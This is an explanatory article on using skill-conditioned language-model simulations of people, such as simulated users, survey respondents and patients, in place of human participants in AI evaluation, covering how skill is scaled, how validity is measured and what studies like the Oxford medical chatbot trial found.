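# Skill-conditioned models of people as stand-ins for human participants in AI evaluation

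## What a stand-in is and how skill and validity are measured

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a stand-in is a model that takes the place of a human participant in a study or test. Many tests of AI systems need a person to use the assistant, judge its answers, try to make it fail or play alongside it. Developers often use a model instead because recruiting people for every test is expensive, and a test with different people each time is hard to repeat. Some stand-ins are skill-conditioned, which means they take a level of competence as an input, so one model can behave like a beginner or an expert.

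Suppose a company sells a spreadsheet assistant and wants to know how well beginners do with it. It has no beginners to test, so it uses a model of a beginner that types requests, reads the replies and decides when the task is done. The company runs the model through 200 tasks, and 60% end in a correct spreadsheet. Whether the company can rely on that figure for people depends on how it built the model, whether the model's skill matches a beginner's, and what kind of agreement with real beginners anyone has checked.

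### The parts a stand-in can play

The stand-in in the company's test is a user simulator, a model (usually a language model) that plays the user in a conversation with the AI system under test. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) lists two uses for user simulators, running cheap, repeatable evaluations and producing training data, and argues that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful.

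A stand-in can also be an overseer, who judges whether an AI system's output is right or acceptable. The same model often acts as both user and overseer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated customers in a customer-service test with real people, and treats writing the customer's messages and rating the service as separate roles. The separation matters for skill because a model that writes like a beginner might still grade the service as an expert would.

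In red-teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour, the stand-in may be the attacker. It may also be the target, the person the AI system tries to persuade or deceive. The remaining role is partner or opponent in a game. Chess sites have long weakened their programs so that ordinary players can practise against them.

### How developers build one

The most direct method is to train an imitation model, which learns from records of what people did to predict what a person would do next. If the records are labelled by skill, developers can train a separate model for each level or give a single model the level as an input. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained separate models, called Maia, on online chess games sorted by the players' ratings. This method needs many records with skill labels. The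 spreadsheet company may well have logs of its users, but software logs seldom record how competent the user was.

A persona prompt tells a language model what kind of person to act as, for instance a 58-year-old bookkeeper who has never written a formula. It needs no records, so the model relies on its general training, which may contain very little about how such a bookkeeper works. Researchers call it silicon sampling when they prompt a model with many profiles and treat the answers as a sample of human respondents.

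Developers can also train a finished language model further on human data, which is called fine-tuning. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur keeps the original model's breadth, and its behaviour is now partly based on what people did in those experiments.

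A "digital twin" is a model of one named individual. Its builders usually give a language model that person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts and ask it how the person would respond to something new. Many twins together can represent a population. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built 1,271 simulated respondents, one for each person who had answered a Baltimore survey in 2025. They gave each one that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, then used the whole set to predict how residents would answer questions that were new in 2026. The spreadsheet company doesn't need twins, because its question is about beginners as a group.

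### Putting skill on a scale

"Beginner" is a vague setting. Chess has a more exact one in the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Suppose A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,300. With a difference of 200, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so A's expected score, E, is 1/4.16, or about 0.24 per game. Over 100 games, A should score about 24 points. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a win over B raises A's rating by about 24 points, and a loss lowers it by about 8.

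Educational tests work in much the same way, with a question in place of the opponent. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, puts people and questions on a common scale. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a right answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A learner with ability 0.5 has a 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1.5. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, show that the Elo formula gives the same chances after a change of units. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses question difficulties estimated from students' right and wrong answers, with a median of 2,155 answers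 per question.

Evaluators can check the stand-in against either scale. If the company sets its model to an ability of 0.5, the model should solve tasks of difficulty 1.5 about 27% of the time. If it solves 80% of them, it is not performing as a beginner, whatever the prompt specified. Competence leakage is this fault, in which a simulated novice shows knowledge or reasoning that the assigned profile lacks. In *HACHIMI-II* (2026), prompted models scored 78–83% while simulating pupils who had scored 22%.

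A stand-in can pass this check and still make different mistakes from the people it represents. Suppose two learners each get 10 of 20 arithmetic questions right, but one fails every question on fractions while the other makes careless slips throughout. The Rasch model assigns them the same ability, yet an assistant that explains fractions well would help only the first. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated mathematics students were good predictors of question difficulty, but their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only about 31–47% of questions, modestly above chance. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg similarly found that chess programs weakened to human strength still did not play like humans of that strength. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) therefore uses separate measures for the average score of simulated pupils, the spread of their scores,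 and whether they struggle with the same questions as real pupils.

Another difficulty is the assumption that skill is a single quantity. If it is, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when this doesn't hold, the final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A and C each play only B, A gets the top rating. If C plays both of the others and A and B never meet, A gets the bottom rating, even though nobody's play has changed. For the same reason, a beginner setting that developers fitted on one mix of tasks may be wrong for another.

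### What "valid" can mean

Researchers call a stand-in valid based on quite different kinds of agreement with people. These range from weak to strong, with stronger kinds closer to what the company wants to find out.

Plausibility is the weakest measure of validity. A stand-in passes if readers find its transcripts believable or cannot tell them from a real beginner's. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, object that such judgements depend on surface fluency and do not reveal which aspects of human behaviour are missing. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, automated the test by training a classifier to tell real search-engine sessions from simulated ones, then checked whether the simulators that were harder to detect also ranked search systems more accurately. Over 48 runs the correlation was close to zero (+0.09),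 and on one dataset the simulator that was easiest to detect produced the best ranking. The experiment was small, with four simulators and ten artificially constructed search systems, but it shows that a simulator that looks more human does not necessarily rank systems more accurately.

A stricter test is whether the stand-in predicts individual choices correctly. In chess, the usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which the model's top choice is the move the human played. Such scores need a baseline. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that predicting the average human answer for everyone can score well on a survey if people do not differ much. In all four public datasets they examined, this method beat a language model that had a description of each person.

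A stand-in that predicts the average for everybody fails to reproduce the spread of choices. Some real beginners give up after one error and others try ten times, and a company that simulates only the typical beginner will never see the ones who give up. A stand-in can also match the spread but get individual choices wrong, though this may not matter for a question about beginners in general. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling a set of predictions among the people keeps the average and the spread the same while assigning each prediction to the wrong person. Of the 52 empirical papers in their review that applied such predictions, 35 checked only the average answer to each question.

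Companies mostly run tests because they are considering a change, so a stand-in has to predict the effect of that change accurately. Suppose a tutorial raises beginners' success rate from 40% to 46%. A model that predicts 50% without the tutorial and 56% with it is ten points too high both times but gets the six-point effect exactly right. A model that predicts 37% and 49% is only three points off each time, but its predicted effect is 12 points, twice the real one.

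Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models had 1.07 times the error of simple regression models when predicting people's responses, but 2.1 times the error when predicting the effects of the messages. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Choosing the prompt that best fitted individual responses increased the error on effects in 8 of 9 cases. The language models were small and well behind the current best, so the size of these errors may not carry over to stronger models, but the arithmetic of the tutorial example applies to any model.

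Liu and colleagues score whether the simulation agrees with people on an effect's existence and direction separately from whether it agrees on the effect's size. The human result also has to be precise enough to test against. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) shows that when the human benchmark is imprecise, a prediction of no effect can pass the same test of agreement.

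The strictest requirement for a stand-in is that it reach the right verdict on the AI under test. *SimulatorArena* (2025) examines this by comparing the ratings and outcomes that assistants obtain with simulated users and with real ones. However, a verdict can be right for poor reasons, and a simulated user who sounds natural may approve a broken product. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether simulated sessions rank AI systems correctly, whether the simulated users resemble real users as a population, and whether each one keeps to the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. None of the six simulators tested led on all three measures, and the one that ranked the AI systems best was not the one most faithful to users.

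### Ranking and level

Even a verdict can be partly correct. In the invented figures below, real beginners succeed somewhat more often with assistant A than with assistant B, and two simulations are meant to reproduce this difference.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Better assistant | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real beginners | 45% | 40% | A | |
| Simulation 1 | 70% | 60% | A | 22.5 points |
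| Simulation 2 | 44% | 46% | B | 3.5 points |

Simulation 1 ranks the two assistants correctly but gets their success rates wrong. Simulation 2's estimates of the success rates are much closer, but they reverse the ranking. Simulation 1 is therefore more useful to a company that only has to choose between A and B. If the company requires that at least half of beginners succeed with any assistant it releases, Simulation 1 would lead it to release either one by mistake, because fewer than half actually succeed with each.

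*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) treats ranking and level as separate tests for this reason. The Baltimore survey shows the difference. Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions before the 2026 survey went out, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The predicted order of the 22 new questions, from lowest average answer to highest, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real order (1 would be the same order, 0 no relation). Most of the predicted averages were also close, but some were far off. For example, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, and the real figure was 37.5%.

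### The human ceiling

The fair upper bound for a stand-in's agreement with people is the human ceiling, which is how well one group of people predicts another on the same measure. Perfect agreement is an unfair standard because two groups of people do not agree perfectly with each other. Bafna and colleagues estimated the ceiling by randomly splitting the 2026 respondents into halves 1,000 times and correlating the results of the two halves.

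The model predicted which items divide city residents from county residents almost as well as one half predicted the other (0.82 versus 0.88), so it had little room to improve. It clearly failed to predict how much the answers to each question vary, scoring 0.30 where the halves agreed at 0.92. Differences between conservatives and liberals are harder to interpret. The model scored 0.03, but the halves agreed at only 0.35, so there was not much of a pattern to predict.

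A model can exceed a ceiling of this kind because both halves contain sampling noise, while the predictions of a model that captured the underlying pattern would not. If the noise in the halves is independent, a perfect predictor would correlate with a half at roughly the square root of the split-half correlation. For differences between employed and unemployed residents, where the halves correlated at 0.55, that would be about 0.74. The comparison also has to use samples of the same size. On this measure, the model scored 0.57 against all the respondents, which is above the 0.55 ceiling, but only 0.51 against half of them.

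The same idea applies to conversations. In the customer-service experiment, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same 165 tasks. On a 100-point index of behaviour and ratings, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0.

The natural ceiling on the accuracy of a model of one person is how consistently that person repeats their own answers. Hullman and colleagues report a study in which twins built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But a twin gets much of its accuracy from predicting what people in general would answer. Ahn and colleagues used a different dataset, in which people had answered the same questions twice, and removed the average answer to each question. Of the variation that remained, 61.2% was stable from one occasion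 to the next and therefore predictable. The language model accounted for 5.28% of the remaining variation, or about 9% of the stable part.

The spreadsheet company would want a ceiling for beginners in particular, since a mixed group of users may be easier or harder to predict than beginners. It needs enough real beginners to split into two groups, because it can't get this ceiling from the model.

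## The case that simulated participants can replace people

The argument for replacing people comes mostly from social science, where researchers want simulated answers to surveys and experiments. It has four steps:

1. Language models have absorbed an enormous written record of how people think, talk and act.
2. A description of a person in the prompt makes the model respond as that kind of person would.
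3. Simulated participants have reproduced many results that researchers already had from real ones.
4. Researchers can therefore use simulated participants where they have no human results.

Hullman and colleagues discuss this reasoning under the name "validate-then-simulate" and list what its advocates hope to gain. Researchers could study people of the past, as well as elites and small minorities, who are hard to recruit. They could use longer questionnaires, because simulated respondents do not tire, and take designs like the Stanford Prison experiment to new levels of ethical risk. For ordinary surveys, the attraction is saving money and time, and a model answers almost at once. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that response rates have fallen for decades while the cost of each completed interview keeps rising.

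### What language models have absorbed

Models may pick up the structure of human psychology as a by-product of learning language, according to Rotem Monsa of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The Taiwanese news report *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) describes how Monsa's team tested this idea on questions that nobody had yet answered. The team had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric diagnostic manual and the other on astrology books. GPT-4 then predicted the average answers and how the answers to different questions would correlate. When 600 adults filled in the questionnaires, the predictions were close for both, even though the adults' answers did not support the astrological categories. People with one "fire sign" trait, for instance, did not necessarily have the others.

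GPT-4 could not have memorised these answers, so the experiment is good evidence that models have absorbed something general about people. But it tested predictions of group averages, and the team warns that predictions may be worse outside the English-speaking and Western societies that supply most of the training text. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study of 319 published field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on experiments about gender and those from non-Western countries.

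### Silicon sampling

If a model contains many kinds of people, researchers need a way to choose which one it simulates. The economist John Horton proposed giving a language model preferences and putting it through economic experiments, and called the result *homo silicus*. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reports that Horton's simulated agents reproduced the general pattern of human findings on sharing money, fairness, attachment to the status quo and hiring under a minimum wage. Horton suggested that economists use the simulations for the modest purpose of piloting studies and looking for ideas to test on people.

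Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, turned the idea into a method for surveys. Critics often treat a language model's bias as one uniform defect. Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3, the model they used, has many biases, each typical of some group of people, and that the right description will bring out the right one. Their method, silicon sampling, works as follows:

1. Take a real respondent from a national survey. They used the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020.
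2. Turn that person's recorded details, such as age, race, ideology and party, into a short backstory in the first person.
3. Give the backstory to the model and have it complete a sentence about how this person voted.
4. Repeat for every respondent, so that each has one "silicon subject", and compare the two sets of answers.

The real profiles are there to correct the mix of people. The probability of an answer across a whole population is

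P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory)

where the sum runs over all backstories. Without profiles, a model draws on whatever mix of people wrote its training text. Profiles from a national survey correct the second factor, P(backstory), but the first still comes entirely from the model. Tigre and Souto give the example of a company that forecasts demand for a household product. If its simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, it can give them less weight. If the model exaggerates how much young urban shoppers want the product, changing the weights does not help.

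Argyle and colleagues say a model has "algorithmic fidelity" when its patterns of ideas and attitudes match those of real groups, and they set four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text. They should also be able to infer the model's assigned backstory from its answers (backward continuity). The answers should follow naturally from the backstory (forward continuity), and the relationships among answers and personal characteristics should match those in human data (pattern correspondence). *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) checked backward continuity by reconstructing a plausible demographic profile from a simulated interview and comparing it with the profile in the prompt. Only pattern correspondence tests much more than plausibility, because it requires comparing the model's answers with real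 people's.

Tigre and Souto report tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real votes. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two yes-or-no variables would agree if each had a continuous scale underneath. GPT-3's training data ended before the 2020 election, so it did not include the result. For political Independents in 2020, however, the correlation was about 0.02. The backstories included party, and knowing that someone is a Republican is most of what anyone needs to predict that person's vote. When party did not help predict the vote, the other details in the backstory added almost nothing.

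Argyle and colleagues also used 11 survey answers to predict a twelfth, but Ku and colleagues point out that Argyle's team compared the overall pattern of answers and did not check each person's. Ku and colleagues checked individual answers using a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. They gave three language models each respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers to 14 others, and asked how that person had answered the 14. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, while guessing the most common answer for everyone would have scored 46.6%. A conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents scored 58.3%, and Ku and colleagues are impressed that a language model came within about six points of it without such training. But on independence from or unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics,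 the language models averaged 23.3% and the trained model scored 56.1%.

More description does not always help either. Liu and colleagues used ten models to simulate the participants in 12 published studies, first with no persona and then with increasingly detailed ones. Their main score is the expected share of statistical tests on which the simulation and the human study lead to the same conclusion. A full backstory raised this score from 0.52 to 0.59 for GPT-5 Nano but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.48 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's score rose on studies of individual judgement (from 0.50 to 0.67) but fell on strategic games (from 0.51 to 0.20). Both models are small and inexpensive, and larger ones may respond to personas differently.

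The choice of model also matters because developers now train most models on human feedback. Tigre and Souto cite evidence that this moves the opinions models express towards those of liberal, well-educated and better-off Americans. The original GPT-3 had no such training. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compares six models with and without it. Four of the researchers had worked on the original silicon sampling paper.

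### Agents built from interviews

A few demographic facts give a model little information about a person, so the natural next step is to give it more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for two hours about their lives and views. Each person's agent is a language model with the whole interview transcript (6,491 words on average) in its prompt. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated all of these tasks two weeks later.

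On the survey, the agents picked the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. The people repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, and dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives the agents a score of 85%. Agents given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added 14 points. The interview agents' corresponding scores, based on correlations, were 0.80 for personality traits and 0.66 for the economic games. In the games, where participants made choices with money at stake, the interview agents' errors were not significantly smaller than those of agents given only demographics.

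A revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* appeared in April 2026 under the title *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. Agents built from interviews now score 83%, those built from survey answers 82%, and those built from both 86%. Agents given only demographics score 74%, so the interview's advantage over them has shrunk to nine points. The survey result helps anyone who wants cheap stand-ins, because a questionnaire costs much less than a two-hour interview. The scores also suggest, as the revised abstract states, that accuracy levels off quickly as researchers collect more about each person.

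Other studies of digital twins have been less encouraging. Tigre and Souto report that Peng and colleagues (2025) built twins from at least 500 earlier answers per person and found an individual-level correlation of only 0.20 between the twins and the real people. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) describes a new study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. These findings are compatible with Park's 85%, because much of that score comes from predicting what most people would answer.

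### Predicting the results of experiments

Park and colleagues claim more than accurate survey answers. Their agents also replicated the same four of five experiments that the human participants did, and failed on the same fifth. The effect sizes correlated at 0.98. Here are those effects, expressed as the difference between conditions in standard deviations, with the ratio added:

| Experiment | People | Interview agents | Ratio |
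|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and blame | 9.45 | 12.59 | 1.3 |
| Fairness and emotional reaction | 0.40 | 1.48 | 3.7 |
| Third parties stepping into a conflict | 0.90 | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Dehumanisation and violence | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 2.97 | 9.0 |

The correlation of 0.98 depends heavily on the experiment about blame, whose effect is about ten times as large as any other. Across the other four experiments, the correlation is about 0.75. All five effects are larger in the simulation than in people, in one case nine times larger. Someone who used these agents to decide whether an intervention was worth its cost would have seriously overestimated its effect.

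In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments, each run on a nationally representative sample of Americans. They prompted GPT-4 to answer in the role of many different people under each experimental condition, then predicted each effect by subtracting the average answer in one condition from the average in another. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. In 2026 *Nature* published a version that covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

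The studies may have been in GPT-4's training data. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at experiments that had not been published or posted before that data ended, and the correlation remained high. This answers the concern well for these experiments, but not for others. Tigre and Souto describe a study in which a simulated panel came within about four points of the real result on a frequently polled question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. A model can do well on a new experiment because the experiment resembles hundreds of old ones, and still do badly when the subject is new.

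Inflated effects are a harder objection to answer. Correlation can't reveal them, since doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the *Nature* version, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice the real ones. The factor ranges from 1.3 to 9 among Park's five experiments, so researchers can't just halve the predictions and would need human data to find the right factor for a new case. Bickley therefore sees the predictions as useful for choosing which messages to test, and stresses that combining them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The *Nature* version concludes that language models can augment experiments, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can replace participants.

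Simulations also find effects that people do not show. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published studies in psychology and management, in the largest test of this kind that Hullman and colleagues found. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At those rates, if a researcher simulated 200 experiments, half of them with a real effect, the results would be significant for 81 of the 100 with an effect and 83 of the 100 without one. A significant result would therefore be almost no evidence that the effect is real.

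That calculation may be too harsh, because both percentages are the highest across several models and may not come from the same one. Some of the human null results could also be real effects that the original study was too small to detect. Simulated participants also vary less than people, which makes even tiny differences statistically significant, so a stricter threshold might remove some false alarms. Even so, Cui and colleagues did not argue for replacing participants. *The AI interviewer* describes an earlier version of their study, with 154 experiments, in which they recommended simulation as a complement to human studies. In that version, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another). Interactions matter a great deal for skill, because questions such as whether a tutorial helps beginners more than experts are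 about interactions.

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Matching past results, however many, does not guarantee that a simulation's errors will be small in a new case, because the researcher has no human data for that case to check them against. The risk is lowest when the new case differs only slightly from earlier ones, such as a familiar game with more rounds. Simulation is most attractive for uses such as studying people who are difficult or impossible to recruit, and these uses carry the greatest risk. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, likewise find that silicon sampling sometimes approximates human behaviour but is unreliable, and they prefer to use its predictions to supplement human data.

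### Centaur and training on human behaviour

Some optimists accept these faults and expect better training to remove them. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Anthis says another year of work could bring substantial improvements if others join in. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues offer some support in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, where they fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they started from.

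Centaur, the best-known attempt of this kind, is an open language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. They claim that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", which is far broader than anything Horton or Hewitt and colleagues have claimed. As Hullman and colleagues describe, Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicted choices by participants who were not in its training data, and in some cases choices in whole experiments that were not in it. They also compared the model's internal activity with brain scans.

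Much of the dispute over Centaur is about the difference between predicting and simulating. Suppose a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and has picked the left one nine times in a row. A model given this record can predict the tenth choice well just by copying the ninth. A stand-in has no human record to copy, so it has to continue from its own earlier choices, and its errors can build up. For this reason, Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run on its own choices and compared the spread of its behaviour with people's. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues later found that Centaur predicted choices well, but that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's.

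The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur recalled as many as 256 digits in a memory test where people typically recall about seven. This is competence leakage in a model trained specifically to behave like people, and it would make Centaur a poor substitute for a user who forgets what the assistant said three messages ago.

### From surveys to tests of AI systems

The studies led by Argyle, Park and Hewitt describe simulated people by demographics, attitudes or life history, but none sets a level of skill. A company that cites their results in support of a simulated beginner is assuming that a model can simulate a level of competence as easily as a political outlook. To simulate someone who has never written a spreadsheet formula, a model must consistently avoid using knowledge it has. Opinion surveys don't require this, because their questions have no right answers.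 Gati Aher and colleagues encountered the problem in 2023, in some of the first replications of classic studies with simulated participants. When they asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, the more advanced models gave the correct figure for most of the ordinary people they were simulating.

The company also assumes that a model that answers fixed questions accurately will simulate a user accurately in conversation. Every survey respondent reads the same text, but a user's second message depends on how the assistant replied to the first. A simulated beginner who phrases the opening request a little too precisely may get a better reply than a real beginner would, which then improves the rest of the session. Survey results cannot show how large this effect is.

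Finally, the product under test is usually new, so the training data cannot contain anyone's reactions to it. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, come closest to testing simulated participants on new products. They interviewed knowledge workers about how they do their jobs, built an agent of each one, and had both agents and workers evaluate ideas for new AI products. As a group, the agents' ratings resembled the workers', but individual agents did not match the people they represented. A company might therefore use such agents to estimate how popular an idea would be, though the workers rated only ideas and had not used the products.

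## The case that people must still be tested

People who want to keep human participants in AI tests rely most on the trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having certain symptoms, name the possible causes and decide what to do. Most of the participants had a chatbot to help.

### The Oxford trial

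Three doctors revised ten written scenarios until they agreed on the right next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

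When the chatbots received the full text of the scenarios without a human involved, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. The chatbots alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose next steps about as well as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

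Users often left out symptoms, so the chatbot had less information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the three chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate without users.

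The second loss came after the chatbot replied. About two-thirds of conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the final answers did. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The chatbots' inconsistency made this harder. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

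### Simulated patients in the same trial

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, much as benchmarks for customer-service agents use simulated customers. They adapted what was then the leading prompt for simulated medical conversations, instructing the model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. This persona prompt is a form of skill conditioning, with medical skill set to zero. Ten simulated patients discussed each scenario with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in all.

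| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced roughly half of the drop in performance from chatbots alone to people with chatbots when the task was naming conditions, and none of the drop when the task was choosing a next step. A developer with only the simulated results would have concluded that members of the public using these chatbots could choose a next step as well as the chatbots could alone. The simulation also had no control group, so it could not have shown that people did no better with a chatbot than without one.

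The simulated patients varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer could not learn from these results what proportion of users a chatbot would mislead.

The simulation might still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by using the simulated patients' score on each scenario to predict the human score. For next steps, the regression slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots. A slope of 0.33 means that a ten-point difference in the simulation goes with a difference of about three points among people. These slopes make the simulation look a little worse than it was, because a simulation can sort scenarios correctly and still have a low slope. If people succeed 30% of the time on scenarios that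 simulated patients always fail, and 60% of the time on those they always pass, the slope is only 0.30. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With slopes near zero, rescaling the simulated scores would not make them useful predictors. The main uncertainty is that each slope rests on ten scenarios, with margins of error as wide as ±0.51.

The rerun tested one model with one prompt, so it doesn't show that every simulated patient would fail. That model, GPT-4o, could name a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases from the scenario alone, but the prompt asked it to behave as if it could not. Competence leakage may therefore explain much of the gap, though the experiment did not test for it.

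The trial is also old for this field. It ran from August to October 2024, and all three chatbots are now far behind the best models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current models. Syfrah lists a registered trial with a similar design, in which lay people diagnose themselves using either DeepSeek or a search engine.

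*SymptomAI* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a system that interviews users about their symptoms, as a doctor would, which should reduce the first of the two losses. When tested on a broad national sample of real users, the system compared favourably with published results for other symptom checkers. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what people can achieve with a chatbot today. It is still an open question whether today's simulated patients would predict today's human results.

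### Lost variety

Simulated samples tend to bunch around typical answers, even when their average is right. The all-or-nothing results in the Oxford rerun are an extreme case. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a nine-item questionnaire. Real respondents scored 8.09 on an index of how varied the answer sheets were, while patients simulated by GPT-4o-mini scored 2.23. Adding a biography to the prompt lowered the simulated patients' score to 1.95. Adding five real answer sheets raised it to 4.51, compared with 8.10 for the real respondents.

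The same could easily happen with skill, where a stand-in set to a beginner's test score may only ever show the most typical weakness.

Variety across a whole population is harder to measure, because a simulation can get the percentage of people with each trait right and still combine the traits wrongly. Suppose half of a spreadsheet's users can write formulas and never ask for help, while the other half can't write formulas and constantly ask for help. A simulation could match both percentages even if its formula writers were the ones constantly asking for help, and a company would then be testing its assistant on a kind of user it doesn't have.

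Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that detects this. They treat each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions, and the distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, works as follows:

1. For each real person, find the nearest simulated respondent and record the distance.
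2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the simulation serves the people it represents worst.
3. Do the same with the nearest other real person in place of the nearest simulated one.
4. Divide the first figure by the second.

A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse. In a check, fresh samples of real people did score 1.00.

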